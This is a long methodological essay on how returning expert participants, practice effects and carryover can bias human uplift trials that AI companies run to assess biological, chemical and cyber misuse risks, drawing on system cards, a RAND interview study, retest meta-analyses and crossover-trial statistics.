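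Anthropic changed other trials between rounds. For Mythos Preview, the biologists who wrote catastrophic scenarios worked individually. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The new format should reduce what a returning biologist can reuse, but it also means that the two models' results can't be compared to find a trend, even with a complete list of who returned.

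In June Anthropic also ran a chemistry trial in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. It reports significant uplift for the chemists with the model over the other three. If one of three control participants has worked with an earlier model on a similar task, a third of the control group has knowledge it is supposed to lack. One such participant would hardly affect the results of a trial with several hundred people.

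For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. No control arm in 2026 can fully recreate that baseline, but a returning participant assigned to the control arm may match it less closely than almost any newcomer, because she may have already spent 16 hours on the same type of task with a model that had no safeguards.

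### Rounds without human participants

An organiser can avoid tiring out a panel by not using it for every model. Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming or uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.8 because it considered the model no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. For chemical risks, the company referred to red-teamers' findings on Mythos Preview and treated them as an upper limit for Opus 4.8.

The approach depends on knowing which model is stronger, and automated tests may not settle that. Anthropic made the same decision for Claude Opus 5 in July, with Mythos 5 as the stronger model, yet Opus 5 matched or slightly exceeded Mythos 5 on several automated biology tests. To argue that Opus 5 was weaker in practice, the company described three runs in which a model had 24 hours to plan and carry out a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs the project called for, while one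 Opus 5 run produced 17 and the other none. These runs give some information about how the models handle a long task, but they are very little evidence for deciding that human participants are unnecessary. A trial with a few fresh experts would have directly tested the assumption that Opus 5 was weaker.

Organisers can also avoid recalling experts by reusing their earlier scores. For a task in which the participant designs RNA sequences, Anthropic compares every model with 57 people whom Dyno Therapeutics has tested since 2018. These people don't have to return, so their scores can't improve with practice. The comparison shows whether a model matches skilled people at the task, but not how much it would help them. Stored scores are also hard to extend. When Dyno introduced two additional measures for this task, Anthropic had no human results for them.

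An organiser could store the results of a control arm in the same way, which would reduce the need for new control participants, who are expensive and whose results add nothing about the new model. This would avoid errors from practice but introduce errors from the passage of time, because biologists' tools and habits change and a stored control arm becomes less and less like the people in the new AI arm.

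One version of the RNA task resembles the problem of returning experts. The model first reads eight reports on earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, along with their scores, and then tries to do better. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 improved on every measure except one, but they had much more time than in the ordinary version, which could also explain the improvement. Anthropic does not compare these results directly with the human scores, because the people had no access to earlier attempts.

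The same reasoning applies to experts. A biologist who writes a virology protocol for the second time has access to at least her own earlier attempt, and possibly to what a model told her about it. Her score is therefore not comparable with a newcomer's, just as the model's score is not comparable with the 57 people's. The models' gains do not show how much people benefit from such access.

### What practitioners told RAND's researchers

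System cards describe finished trials, while Paskov and colleagues asked the people who run trials what goes wrong in them. For this RAND-led study, they found interviewees through published studies and recommendations from other experts. They approached 53 people and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Two researchers independently coded each transcript, and the team grouped the codes into nine challenges and nine possible solutions.

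None of the nine challenges is about reusing participants. The closest two are that people's skill with AI keeps changing and that results are hard to compare across models and over time. On comparing results, one interviewee imagined researchers running another study with the same group six months later. By then "the world has probably changed in pretty meaningful ways", and people more familiar with language models will perform differently.

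This remark comes closer than any other in the interviews to a practitioner's judgement on returning experts, but it is about people growing more familiar with AI in general, which affects newcomers too. The interviewee did not mention what participants learn from the trial itself.

Another interviewee had doubts about recruiting a new group for a second model. If both interviewees are right, an organiser has no good choice. But both were speaking hypothetically. Paskov and colleagues quote them as experienced observers, and neither gives results from a repeated trial.

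Most interviewees had little chance to learn about returning participants, since ten of the 16 had worked on only one uplift study. The studies they discussed also differed considerably from Anthropic's expert trials. They had a median of 110 participants, whom the organisers recruited mostly through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. Six of the 16 studies were mainly about biology, and seven looked at least partly at misuse by an attacker. An organiser who needs 110 students or software users can usually find new ones. The pressure to ask people back is greatest in small expert trials, and these interviewees could say less about those.

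Paskov and colleagues report that researchers sometimes select more curated samples to make results less variable or to keep participants from leaving, and accept a smaller or less representative group. This may be reasonable within one study, because half-finished protocols are of little use and each departure from a group of ten is a serious loss.

The drawback grows if an organiser makes the same trade-off in every round. Suppose a panel starts with ten very reliable experts and ten less reliable ones, and 90 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second return each time. After three more rounds, about seven reliable experts and two less reliable ones remain. The reliable share has risen from half to more than three-quarters, although nobody decided to change it. The effect on uplift depends on whether reliable people also get more help from AI, which the interviews do not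 cover.

The study's interviewees raised two other challenges about single trials that become more serious with a standing panel. One is that participants talk to each other. Paskov and colleagues describe this risk as greatest in close groups such as classrooms, laboratories and workplaces. A dozen virologists who meet at every round can become such a group. If one of them used the model last time and tells a colleague how she solved a difficult step, the colleague carries that knowledge into the control arm, even though the colleague's record shows no exposure to the model.

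The interviewees suggested keeping the trial arms apart, scheduling them at different times and recruiting from scattered places, though the last may be impossible in a specialty where most people know each other. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and the researchers can drop their data. An organiser could also ask then what people had heard from earlier participants, because such talk breaks no rule but affects the results in the same way.

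The other challenge is expectations, because researchers can't hide from participants whether they have a model. A newcomer's expectations come from the news and ordinary use. A returning expert also remembers how the last model did on this type of task, and if it wasted her time, she may give up on the new one after an hour. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers can treat expectations as a distortion or as part of realistic use. The first view seems more appropriate for returning experts, because their disappointment with an earlier test model comes from having been in a previous trial and gives a company no information about attackers.

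Interviewees proposed shared libraries of standard tasks, but these could make the problem worse. They would save organisations from each inventing their own tasks and make results easier to compare, which is a strong argument for using them in automated tests and large trials. But vetted experts may work for more than one organisation. If several companies use the same task, a biologist who has done it for one of them is a returning participant for all the others, and none of them can see this in its own records. An organiser would have to ask about earlier trials elsewhere, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent the biologist from answering in full. Libraries with several equally difficult versions of each task would be safer for small expert panels.

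The absence of reuse from the study's list of challenges is weak evidence that it causes no trouble. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, despite repeated attempts to reach more, and companies are the organisations most likely to test successive models on the same people. Fourteen interviewees worked at institutions in the United States. The later interviews added few new themes, but Paskov and colleagues did not formally test whether further interviews would have added more. The interviews also took place before Anthropic published the expert trials of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

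### What organisers would have to disclose

The Mythos Preview card states how many biologists were in each arm, how many hours they had and over how many days. This addresses one of the interviewees' complaints, that system cards often leave out how long participants worked. The cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 describe the make-up of the teams in similar detail. In their accounts of the human-run tests, the three cards do not state how many participants had been in an earlier trial, or whether any rule limited their return. This does not show that the same biologists came back, since all of them may have been new.

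An organiser could help readers judge whether returning participants affected the result by reporting how many people in each arm had taken part before, how often, and whether they had worked with a model or in a control arm. The organiser could also publish the main result with and without the returning participants. If the two results are close, readers have less reason to worry, although a sizeable effect could still go unnoticed in an arm of six or twelve people.

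The number of returning biologists does not help anyone build a weapon, so security is a weaker objection to publishing these figures than to publishing most details of a misuse trial. Paskov and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as a publication that omits key details of method for safety reasons. Privacy is a better objection, since in a small specialty colleagues might be able to identify people from a breakdown of six. One interviewee proposed different levels of access for different readers. The organiser could then publish a total and show the breakdown to an outside reviewer. A common reporting standard such as STREAM, which covers chemical and biological evaluations in AI companies' model reports, could make the format uniform.

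Companies may already hold the best direct evidence on returning experts. The two well-known novice trials in biology can't provide it because each covers a single round, and METR's repeated study of software developers did not involve misuse. An organiser that has run several rounds of expert trials has the scores and presumably knows who took part in each round. It could compare returning and new participants who worked with the same model in the same round, then combine the differences across rounds. Interviewees told Paskov and colleagues that uplift studies produce unusually rich logs of what participants ask and how the model responds. The organiser could use these logs to check, for instance, whether returning experts start using the model sooner or challenge its plans more often.

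Such an analysis would be much cheaper than a new trial but less reliable than an experiment. Experts who accept a second invitation may have been better, or keener on AI, from the start. The organiser would have to compare their first-round scores with those of experts who did not return, and adjust for any difference, before attributing any remaining advantage to practice.

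## Experiments on repeating a test

The published system cards do not compare returning experts with new ones, but psychologists have measured for decades how much people improve when they retake a test. On average, a second attempt raises scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the ranking to about the 60th percentile.

The participants in these experiments worked without AI, so the results can indicate how much practice might raise scores in a control arm (g₀ in the formula for uplift), but not how much it would raise them in an AI arm.

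### How much people gain from another attempt

Several *meta-analyses* have each combined the results of many retest studies into one estimate. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) covered tests of cognitive ability. *Scoring Higher the Second Time Around* (Calamia, Markon and Tranel, 2012) covered the tests that neuropsychologists use to follow changes in a patient's mental functions. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) and *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) focused more on third and fourth attempts than the earlier two did. Working memory capacity is the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

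| Meta-analysis | Tests | Evidence | Gain from first to second attempt (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausknecht and colleagues | Cognitive ability | 50 studies, 134,436 people | 0.26 |
| Calamia and colleagues | Neuropsychological | Nearly 1,600 separate results | 0.16 to 0.34, depending on the ability |
| Scharfen and colleagues | Cognitive ability | 122 studies, 153,185 people | About the same as Hausknecht's |
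| Scharfen and colleagues | Working memory | 68 studies, 3,281 people | 0.28 |

People keep improving for a while after the second attempt. In the working-memory studies, they gained another 0.18 standard deviations at the third attempt and 0.21 at the fourth, but later gains were too small to distinguish from zero. By the fourth attempt, they scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than at the first. The separate gains add up to slightly less because different studies contribute to each figure. In the meta-analysis of cognitive ability in general, scores stopped rising after the third attempt.

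The first repetition seems to matter most, but an organiser can't assume that all the learning happens in an expert's first round. Only 13 studies included a fourth attempt, so the figures for later attempts are less certain.

The gain also varies widely between tests. Scharfen and colleagues estimate that for 95 per cent of working-memory tests and settings, the true gain at the second attempt lies between 0.07 and 0.50 standard deviations. An organiser therefore can't correct the results of a virology trial by subtracting the average of 0.28 from the literature.

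The practice effect shrinks slowly as the wait between rounds grows. A straight line fitted to the working-memory results starts at a gain of 0.32 standard deviations for an immediate second attempt and falls by 0.005 a week. At that rate, the gain would still be 0.19 after half a year and would take more than a year to disappear. Half of the groups in the meta-analysis were retested within three weeks, so the line is a poor guide to what happens after a year. *Implications of short term retest effects for longitudinal change* (Salthouse and Tucker-Drob, 2008) cites studies that detected gains five and even twelve years after the first test.

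### What people learn from a test

Practice can improve three things. Suppose our virologist repeats exactly the same exercise in the autumn. She may remember *specific items*, such as the temperature she got wrong in the spring. She may be more *familiar with the format*, so that she knows how much detail the graders want and how to divide up 16 hours. She may also have gained *real skill*, because she spent two days reading about a procedure she had never carried out.

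When people score higher on retaking a short cognitive test, improved skill probably contributes least to the gain. Scharfen and colleagues cite an argument by Lievens and others that simply retaking a test is unlikely to improve a complex ability such as reasoning, and more likely to reduce anxiety, make the task familiar and help people find tricks that suit it. In one of Lievens's studies, second scores reflected memory more and general mental ability less than first scores did.

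A biologist can learn a great deal about a laboratory procedure in a two-day expert exercise, whereas half an hour of number puzzles won't make anyone much more intelligent. A company interested in practised users may want to include that learning in its estimate, but not gains from familiarity with the rubric.

Organisers can give returning participants a new version of the task, which psychologists call an *alternate form*. Participants then can't reuse remembered answers or knowledge that applies only to the old version, such as the details of one procedure. They still keep their familiarity with the format and any skills that are useful for both versions.

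In experiments, alternate forms reduce the gain from repeating a test by varying amounts. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of software that writes test questions, reports an average gain of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people repeat the identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternate one. By these figures, an alternate form removes a little under half of the gain. Hausknecht and colleagues also found larger gains with identical forms. In the working-memory studies, though, the gain was almost the same with alternate forms (0.30) as with identical ones (0.32).

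The most likely explanation for this disagreement is that some alternate forms barely differ from the originals. In many working-memory tests, the alternate form uses the same digits or letters in a new order, so a strategy that worked the first time works again. The review reports that, more generally, people often improve almost as much when new questions differ only on the surface as when they repeat the old ones. The working-memory comparison is also imperfect because almost half of the results lacked information on which form people took, and the two forms were common in different kinds of test.

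At the other extreme, *Feasibility of Digital Memory Assessments in an Unsupervised and Remote Study Setting* tested people's memory every week for up to twelve weeks and never showed them the same item twice. It found little or no practice effect, and suggests that people had learned a better strategy where small gains remained. But new items should reduce practice effects more in a test of how well people remember items than in a task that consists of planning and writing. Wing's *Practice Effects with Traditional Mental Test Items* may be a better guide to expert trials. It found small but consistent gains among recent graduates applying for jobs with the United States government, even though they took a different form of the test the second time.

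In a misuse trial, swapping one virus for a similar one while keeping the same steps and rubric would therefore do little to reduce the advantage returning experts have from earlier trials. A version that requires a different procedure should reduce it more, but is also more likely to be harder or easier than the old one, and an organiser could mistake the effect of that difference for a change in the model.

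### Professionals and longer exercises

Most retest studies are very different from an expert trial. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again* (Schleicher, Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2010) reports that 84 per cent of the studies that Hausknecht and colleagues combined took place in education. Two studies of people doing professional tasks are more similar to an expert trial, and their results differ greatly from each other.

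The larger gain comes from a hospital study, *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* (Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues, 2014), which gave trainee doctors ten minutes to read the electronic health records (EHRs) of a simulated intensive-care patient. The researchers had hidden 14 safety problems in each case, such as a wrong dose of antibiotics, and counted how many the doctors noticed. This resembles Anthropic's count of critical failures, although Anthropic's participants have to avoid mistakes in their own plans and the doctors had to find someone else's.

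Twenty-five doctors did the exercise twice, with a different patient the second time. They noticed about 40 per cent of the 14 problems on the first attempt and about 63 per cent on the second. Twenty of the doctors had more than four weeks between attempts.

The two cases were about equally hard, so the doctors did not improve simply because the second patient was easier. More than a hundred doctors doing the exercise for the first time noticed 39.5 per cent of the problems in one case and 39.4 per cent in the other. The researchers also used the cases in both orders and found a similar improvement each way. The 25 doctors came back because they were working in intensive care on a day when the researchers were testing, not because they had done badly. Their first scores were about the same as everyone else's.

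The doctors may also have learned from treating patients between the two sessions. Stephenson and colleagues think this explains little of the gain, because returning doctors did better than even the most senior group of first-timers, who noticed 49 per cent. A more serious complication is that, straight after the first session, an instructor showed every doctor what they had missed and where to find it in the records. Nobody repeated the exercise without this debriefing, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from practice and how much from teaching.

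Schleicher and colleagues studied applicants for professional posts at a United States government agency, who received far less feedback. In one test, applicants had about an hour to read a business case of some ten pages and write a memo with recommendations, which two trained assessors scored. Those who failed could take a parallel version, and 2,060 did so, a little over a year later on average. Their memo scores rose by only 0.12 standard deviations.

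Even that small gain may not be due to practice. All these applicants had failed the first time, and some had probably just had a bad day. People selected for a low score tend to do better next time even if they have learned nothing, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The effect is likely to be strong here because applicants' first and second memo scores were only weakly related.

Feedback may account for much of the difference between the two studies. The agency told applicants their overall score and the pass mark, and only about a tenth asked for separate scores on each test. The doctors, by contrast, had an instructor who showed them every problem they had missed. Hausknecht and colleagues also found larger gains when people had coaching. The two studies differ in other ways, including the time between attempts, so comparing them doesn't establish how much feedback mattered. Still,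 an organiser who plans to invite experts back has good reason not to show them their marked protocols.

The gain from repeating a test also depends on the type of task. The same applicants improved by 0.42 standard deviations in a group discussion without an appointed leader, more than three times as much as on the memo. Perhaps they had written many memos before but had never had to persuade a group of rivals. If so, a biologist who writes protocols for a living would gain little from writing another, but might gain much more from a second attempt at an unusual exercise, such as planning with a language-model specialist under a time limit.

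These studies make it hard to predict whether experts learn more from practice than other people do. Schleicher and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis by Kulik and others in which people of low, medium and high ability gained 0.17, 0.40 and 0.80 standard deviations, which would suggest large gains for people with doctorates. But among the doctors, those with the lowest first scores improved most. Regression to the mean would also produce this pattern, and someone who found most of the problems the first time has fewer left to find.

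### Practice in cyber exercises

Evidence on repeated cyber exercises is much thinner. In a *capture-the-flag* contest, players look for weaknesses in computer systems or files to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one novice for almost a year. She was a computer science student and one of the paper's two authors. She practised on beginners' puzzles with an AI system that can plan and run security tools, then used it on five puzzles from an Austrian national contest. The researchers compared her with 29 people who had attempted the same contest and answered a survey.

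The study illustrates how hard it can be to separate the effects of practice and AI. By the time the student attempted the contest puzzles, she had months of experience with both hacking and this particular AI system. She did not attempt comparable puzzles without AI, and nobody else followed the same programme, so her results can't show how much each contributed.

Reusing the identical task would be even riskier in a cyber trial than in biology. A returning biologist still has to write the protocol again, but a player who remembers where the weakness is can go straight to it. New puzzles would remove this advantage, but returning players would still have their skill with the tools, which they can use on almost any puzzle, with or without an AI model.

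### How large the effect could be in a virology trial

A gain in standard deviations means little until it is set against the difference between two models. On Anthropic's virology exercise, the groups with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview differed by 2.3 critical failures on average. Suppose that the standard deviation between participants is 12 points on the 96-point rubric and 2.5 critical failures. Both figures are assumptions. The working-memory results would then translate as follows:

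| Attempt | Gain over the first attempt (standard deviations) | Rubric points gained | Critical failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.28 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Third | 0.51 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Fourth | 0.81 | 9.7 | 2.0 |

If everyone in the group with the newer model had done the exercise once before, practice would account for 0.7 of the 2.3-failure difference, a little less than a third. With three previous attempts each, practice would account for nearly all of it. The effect would increase in proportion to the standard deviation.

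The hospital study gives a more worrying estimate. The doctors missed about 60 per cent of the problems the first time and 37 per cent the second, a drop of roughly two-fifths. If the biologists who used Opus 4.6 had repeated the exercise with the same model and improved by the same proportion, their average would have fallen from 6.6 failures to about 4.0, which is below the 4.3 that Anthropic reported for the better model.

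Both estimates may be too high or too low for misuse trials. Cognitive tests may exaggerate practice effects because they often use unfamiliar tasks that people have to get used to, while biologists already know what a protocol looks like. They may also understate these effects, because participants in a test lasting minutes have little time to learn anything of substance and can't easily read up on the tasks afterwards. An expert who has struggled with a difficult step for a day may look up the answer the following week out of curiosity. Scharfen and colleagues also note an argument that complex tasks produce larger gains because they leave more room for strategies.

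These calculations are for comparing two groups that both have a model. They don't apply to uplift, where equal gains in the two arms cancel out.

### A design that measures practice

To measure practice effects in both arms, an organiser can use a *Solomon four-group design*, which takes its name from the psychologist Richard Solomon. Researchers originally used it to find out whether taking a test before a course changes how people score after it. In a misuse trial it would work like this:

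1. The organiser recruits experts who agree in advance to attend two sessions, one in the spring and one in the autumn.
2. Chance decides which half attends the spring session. They do one version of the task without AI, and the others do nothing.
3. In the autumn everyone does a second version. Chance again decides, separately within each half, who has the new model and who works without it.
4. Graders score all the autumn work without knowing who wrote it or who attended in the spring.

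The following scores are invented.

| Group | Spring session | Autumn session | Average score in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | With the model | 69 |
| B | Yes | Without the model | 50 |
| C | No | With the model | 65 |
| D | No | Without the model | 40 |

Practice adds 10 points without the model (group B versus group D) but only 4 with it (group A versus group C), perhaps because newcomers using the model already get reminders of what a protocol should contain. Measured uplift is 25 points among new participants (65 − 40) and 19 among practised ones (69 − 50). A panel of returning experts would therefore give an uplift estimate 6 points lower than a trial of newcomers.

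Because chance decides which half of the experts gets practice in the spring session, comparing the two halves doesn't depend on who chooses to come back, unlike comparing returning and new experts in an ordinary standing panel. This protection weakens if people leave because they disliked the spring session, since the other half had no such reason to leave.

The experts work without AI in the spring so that the organiser doesn't mistake carryover from an older model for practice.

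The main obstacle is the number of people needed. The organiser would need about 400 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average practice effect of 0.28 standard deviations at the usual significance level. Detecting a difference of the same size between the practice effects in the two arms would take about 1,600. With twelve experts in each group, the design could detect only very large effects.

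An organiser could instead run the experiment once with biology students or recent graduates, using a harmless protocol, a public model and the same type of rubric as in the expert trials. Students are easier to find, and the task would not require vetting. The result would still be an estimate for less experienced people, but they would be doing similar work to the experts, half of them with AI.

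## Experiments in which people switch conditions

An expert on a standing panel may have access to the model in one round and only the internet in the next. Medical researchers often switch patients between treatments on purpose, because comparing each patient with herself takes far fewer patients than comparing different people. These *crossover trials* are relevant to uplift trials mainly because medical researchers have debated carryover, the effect of an earlier treatment on later results, for decades.

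### How a crossover trial works

In the simplest crossover trial, chance decides whether each participant gets treatment A followed by treatment B, or B followed by A. Researchers subtract each person's result with B from her result with A and average the differences. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, illustrate this with ten imaginary participants, five in each order:

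| Order | Average in period 1 | Average in period 2 | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 30.6 | 21.0 | 9.6 |
| B then A | 22.2 | 30.0 | 7.8 |

The estimated effect is 8.7, the average of 9.6 and 7.8, with a standard error of 0.67. An analysis of period 1 alone would compare two different groups of five people. Its estimate would be similar, at 8.4, but its standard error would be about 1.1.

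Counterbalancing the order also removes the effect of ordinary practice. If everyone does better in the second period, the difference (A minus B) shrinks for people who had A first and grows by the same amount for people who had B first, so the average difference stays the same.

The saving in participants depends on how much people differ from each other. By the formulas in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (Koner, 2024), a crossover needs a quarter as many people as an ordinary trial if lasting differences between people account for half of the variance in scores. Ten virologists could then take the place of 40, although each would have to work twice. If lasting differences account for four-fifths of the variance, a crossover needs only a tenth as many people.

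Some people who follow AI and biosecurity have proposed crossover designs for expert uplift trials because experts are harder to match than novices. Novices with almost no laboratory experience are roughly interchangeable, but a researcher three years past her doctorate and a professor with twenty years in virology are not. Each expert would do one task with only the internet and a different task of similar difficulty with a model, and half would use the model first. The organiser would not need to find two groups of equally good experts. Random assignment would probably make the groups similar enough in a trial with a hundred experts, but expert trials have had only a dozen or two.

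Dropouts harm crossover trials more than ordinary trials. Li and colleagues point out that a participant who misses one period provides no within-person comparison. An expert who finishes one 16-hour session and declines the other therefore contributes much less than she would have in an ordinary trial. The more serious objection to crossovers is that an expert who has just used a model may no longer be a fair comparison for herself.

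### How carryover biases the result

Suppose experts score 40 without a model and 60 with it, so the true uplift is 20 points. Practice adds 5 points to everyone's second score. Experts who use the model first also learn things from it that add another 8 points when they later work without it.

| Order | First session | Second session | AI minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI then control | 60 | 53 | 7 |
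| Control then AI | 40 | 65 | 25 |

The average difference is 16 points. The effects of practice cancel out, but carryover lowers the estimate by 4 points. This is half of the 8 points that experts gained by learning from the model, because only half of the experts used the model before their control session. In Koner's notation, the estimate is τ − λ/2, where τ is the true effect and λ is the carryover from A minus the carryover from B. If both treatments have equal carryover, λ is zero and there is no bias.

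Carryover can also be negative. If experts came to rely on the model and scored 8 points lower without it, the same calculation would give an uplift of 24. Shi and Ye (2023), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, also conclude, with very few statistical assumptions, that positive carryover makes a treatment look weaker, and that negative carryover makes it look stronger and can produce too many false positives.

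Medical researchers may find positive carryover the less worrying of the two, since it won't make a useless drug look effective. In a misuse trial it is the more worrying, because it leads a company to underestimate uplift, and the company may then release a dangerous model without enough safeguards.

A crossover with some carryover can still be good at detecting *whether* there is any uplift. Koner reports Willan and Pater's comparison with an ordinary trial of the same number of people. If lasting differences between people account for half of the variance, the crossover is more likely to detect an effect as long as the carryover is smaller than the effect. In the example, carryover is 8 points and uplift is 20, so the crossover would suit an organiser who only wanted to know whether the model helps. It would be less suitable for a company that had to compare the uplift with a fixed limit.

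### Why knowledge does not wash out

Drug researchers deal with carryover by leaving a gap between treatments, called a *washout period*, in which the first drug leaves the body. The length of the gap should depend on the drug's *half-life*, the time it takes for the amount in the body to fall by half. After five half-lives, about 3 per cent of the drug is left. *Recommendations for a Complete Reporting of Statistical Methods in Veterinary Pharmacology* adds that a drug's effects may outlast the drug, in which case researchers should base the gap on how long the effects last.

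No comparable figure exists for knowledge. Koner notes that a washout removes only biological carryover. If the first treatment has changed how people behave, such as how reliably they take their pills, the change can persist however long the gap. Crossovers are also unsuitable for treatments that permanently change the patient, such as a vaccine (Li and colleagues) or an operation that cures the disease (Koner). When a virologist learns why a step fails, the effect is more like that of a vaccine than that of a painkiller, which wears off.

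People forget, so a long gap between trials should reduce carryover somewhat, but companies release new models much faster than practice gains faded in the retest experiments.

An organiser can instead use alternate forms of the task. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which developers will each work on four software security flaws, each needing a different type of repair, and will alternate between working with and without a language model. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, repairs took an average of 13.8 minutes with the model and 15.6 without it, and success rates were similar. Eight people are too few to draw conclusions about the model, but the pilot shows that the format is workable.

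Biolo and colleagues expect the balanced order to neutralise carryover as well as learning. That seems too optimistic if carryover runs mainly in one direction, as Greenwald warned it can. Developers can't reuse a particular repair because the types of flaw differ, but a developer who has watched a model track down one flaw may search for the next in the same way. Each participant also does one of two warm-up tasks with a model, so everyone will have used a model during the study before reaching a scored control task.

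The problem may be small in this study because the tasks last half an hour and most developers already know what a chatbot can do. An expert who spends 16 hours with an unreleased model without safeguards has much more to learn.

### Why testing for carryover first does not work

Organisers could run a crossover, test for carryover, and use the second session's data only if the test found none. James Grizzle proposed this *two-stage procedure* in 1965, and it became standard textbook advice.

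The first stage tests for carryover by comparing people's total scores. Everyone has had both treatments, so without carryover the two orders should produce the same average total. In the example above, the totals are 113 for experts who had the model first and 105 for the others, so the carryover is 8 points. If the difference is statistically significant, the researcher discards the data from the second period and compares the two groups in the first period only, as in an ordinary trial.

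The test usually misses carryover in a small trial, because the totals include the lasting differences between people that a crossover is supposed to remove. Suppose twelve experts take part, their scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, and half of the variance comes from lasting differences. The standard error of the difference in totals is then 12 points, larger than the 8 points of carryover. Even at the lenient 10 per cent significance level that Grizzle recommended, the test would miss the carryover more than four times in five.

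The procedure also goes wrong when there is no carryover. Suppose that, by chance, the better virologists are in the group that uses the model first. Their totals are higher, so the test wrongly indicates carryover. The organiser then uses only the first session, in which the better virologists had the model and the weaker ones did not, and greatly overestimates the uplift. The within-person comparison she discarded would have been fine, because it isn't affected by which group has the better people.

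This happens because the carryover test and the first-session estimate of uplift use much of the same data. *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial* (Kabaila and Giri, 2008) gives a formula for the correlation between them, which is 0.87 under the assumptions above. In one trial in ten, the test would detect carryover that isn't there, and in those trials the first-session estimate would be too high or too low by about 12 points on average.

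Peter Freeman exposed the problem in 1989. According to Koner, Freeman's simulations showed that the two-stage procedure produces more false positives than its nominal rate even without carryover, and that the excess grows with carryover. The confidence intervals in his simulations also contained the true effect much less often than they should. Kabaila and Giri write that statisticians now widely accept his verdict that the procedure is "too potentially misleading to be of practical use".

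Stephen Senn has since been its most persistent critic. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, he compares testing for carryover to screening people for a disease. No statistician would accept that screening is beneficial without asking how often the test misses cases, how often it raises false alarms and what happens to the people it wrongly identifies. He concludes that an adequate washout is the only defence.

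Researchers still use the procedure, as Senn (2022) complains in *Viewpoint*, more than thirty years after Freeman's paper. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* tested a dementia drug and found carryover in patients' scores on a simple calculation test, so it used only the first period for that test. It found no carryover on two other tests and used both periods for those.

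Statisticians have suggested several repairs. Senn once proposed testing the first-period comparison at a much stricter significance level, one-tenth of the usual level if the carryover test uses 10 per cent. This controls false positives, but a trial of twelve experts would then have very little chance of detecting uplift. Freeman preferred a Bayesian analysis, in which researchers state beforehand how likely they think carryover is. Koner observes that the result then depends heavily on that belief, and organisers of misuse trials have little to base it on.

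Kabaila and Giri constructed an interval that remains valid whatever the carryover and is somewhat shorter if there is none. They also found that researchers who are unsure about carryover usually do better with an ordinary trial that collects the same number of measurements, unless lasting differences between people make up more than about 92 per cent of the variance. For expert panels, this comparison understates the advantage of crossovers a little, because the ordinary trial would need twice as many experts, who are in short supply.

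If Senn is right that washout is the only defence against carryover, an uplift trial that switches experts from the model arm to the control arm has no defence against it, because knowledge does not wash out.

### What a returning control participant brings with her

A virologist who had access to a model in the last round and is now in the control group may remember the protocol it drafted, or at least the order of the steps. She may also remember its troubleshooting advice, such as what to check when a step fails. An organiser can withhold her files and notes from that round but can't stop her from using what she remembers.

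Search terms are easy to overlook, although much of the difficulty in using the internet is knowing what to search for. If a participant learned the name of a method from a model in the spring, all her later searches would be more productive. Her browser history in the autumn would look like that of an unusually well-informed biologist, and nobody reading it could tell where the knowledge came from.

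A standing panel is also harder to analyse than a proper crossover, because the autumn model isn't available in the spring and every expert has to use the two models in the same order. The effects of practice therefore don't cancel out when the organiser compares the same experts' scores with successive models. To compare two models in both orders, the organiser would have to give experts both of them within the same round.

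Random assignment in every round at least lets the organiser measure carryover. After two rounds, some experts will have had a model twice, some will have been controls twice, and the rest will have switched in one direction or the other. Koner recommends a design with these four sequences because it can separate carryover from the effect of the treatment. In a panel, the organiser would compare second-round controls who had a model in the first round with those who did not. Both groups have practised once, so the remaining difference is due to having had the model earlier. With twelve experts, however, each group would have about three people.

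An organiser who wants each expert to serve as her own comparison could avoid this kind of carryover by having everyone work without a model first, then randomly assigning each expert to work with or without one in the second session. No control participant would have used a model in the trial, and the organiser could adjust each expert's second-session score for her first-session score. However, this design would need many more experts than a full crossover. If lasting differences between experts account for half of the variance, it would need about 30 experts, compared with ten for a full crossover and 40 for an ordinary trial. It is still the better choice for an organiser who needs to know the size of the uplift, because carryover would bias the crossover's estimate by an unknown amount.

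### Repeating psychology experiments in the other condition

Direct evidence on people who switch conditions between rounds comes mostly from short psychology experiments. Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015), in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, had people complete the same twelve experiments twice, a few days, a week or a month apart. The differences between conditions shrank markedly the second time, most of all among people who had switched conditions.

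Several of these experiments relied on people seeing only one version of a question. For instance, people choose differently between two policies depending on whether the question describes lives saved or lives lost. Someone who has answered one version may recognise the other and give a consistent answer, which reduces the difference between the groups.

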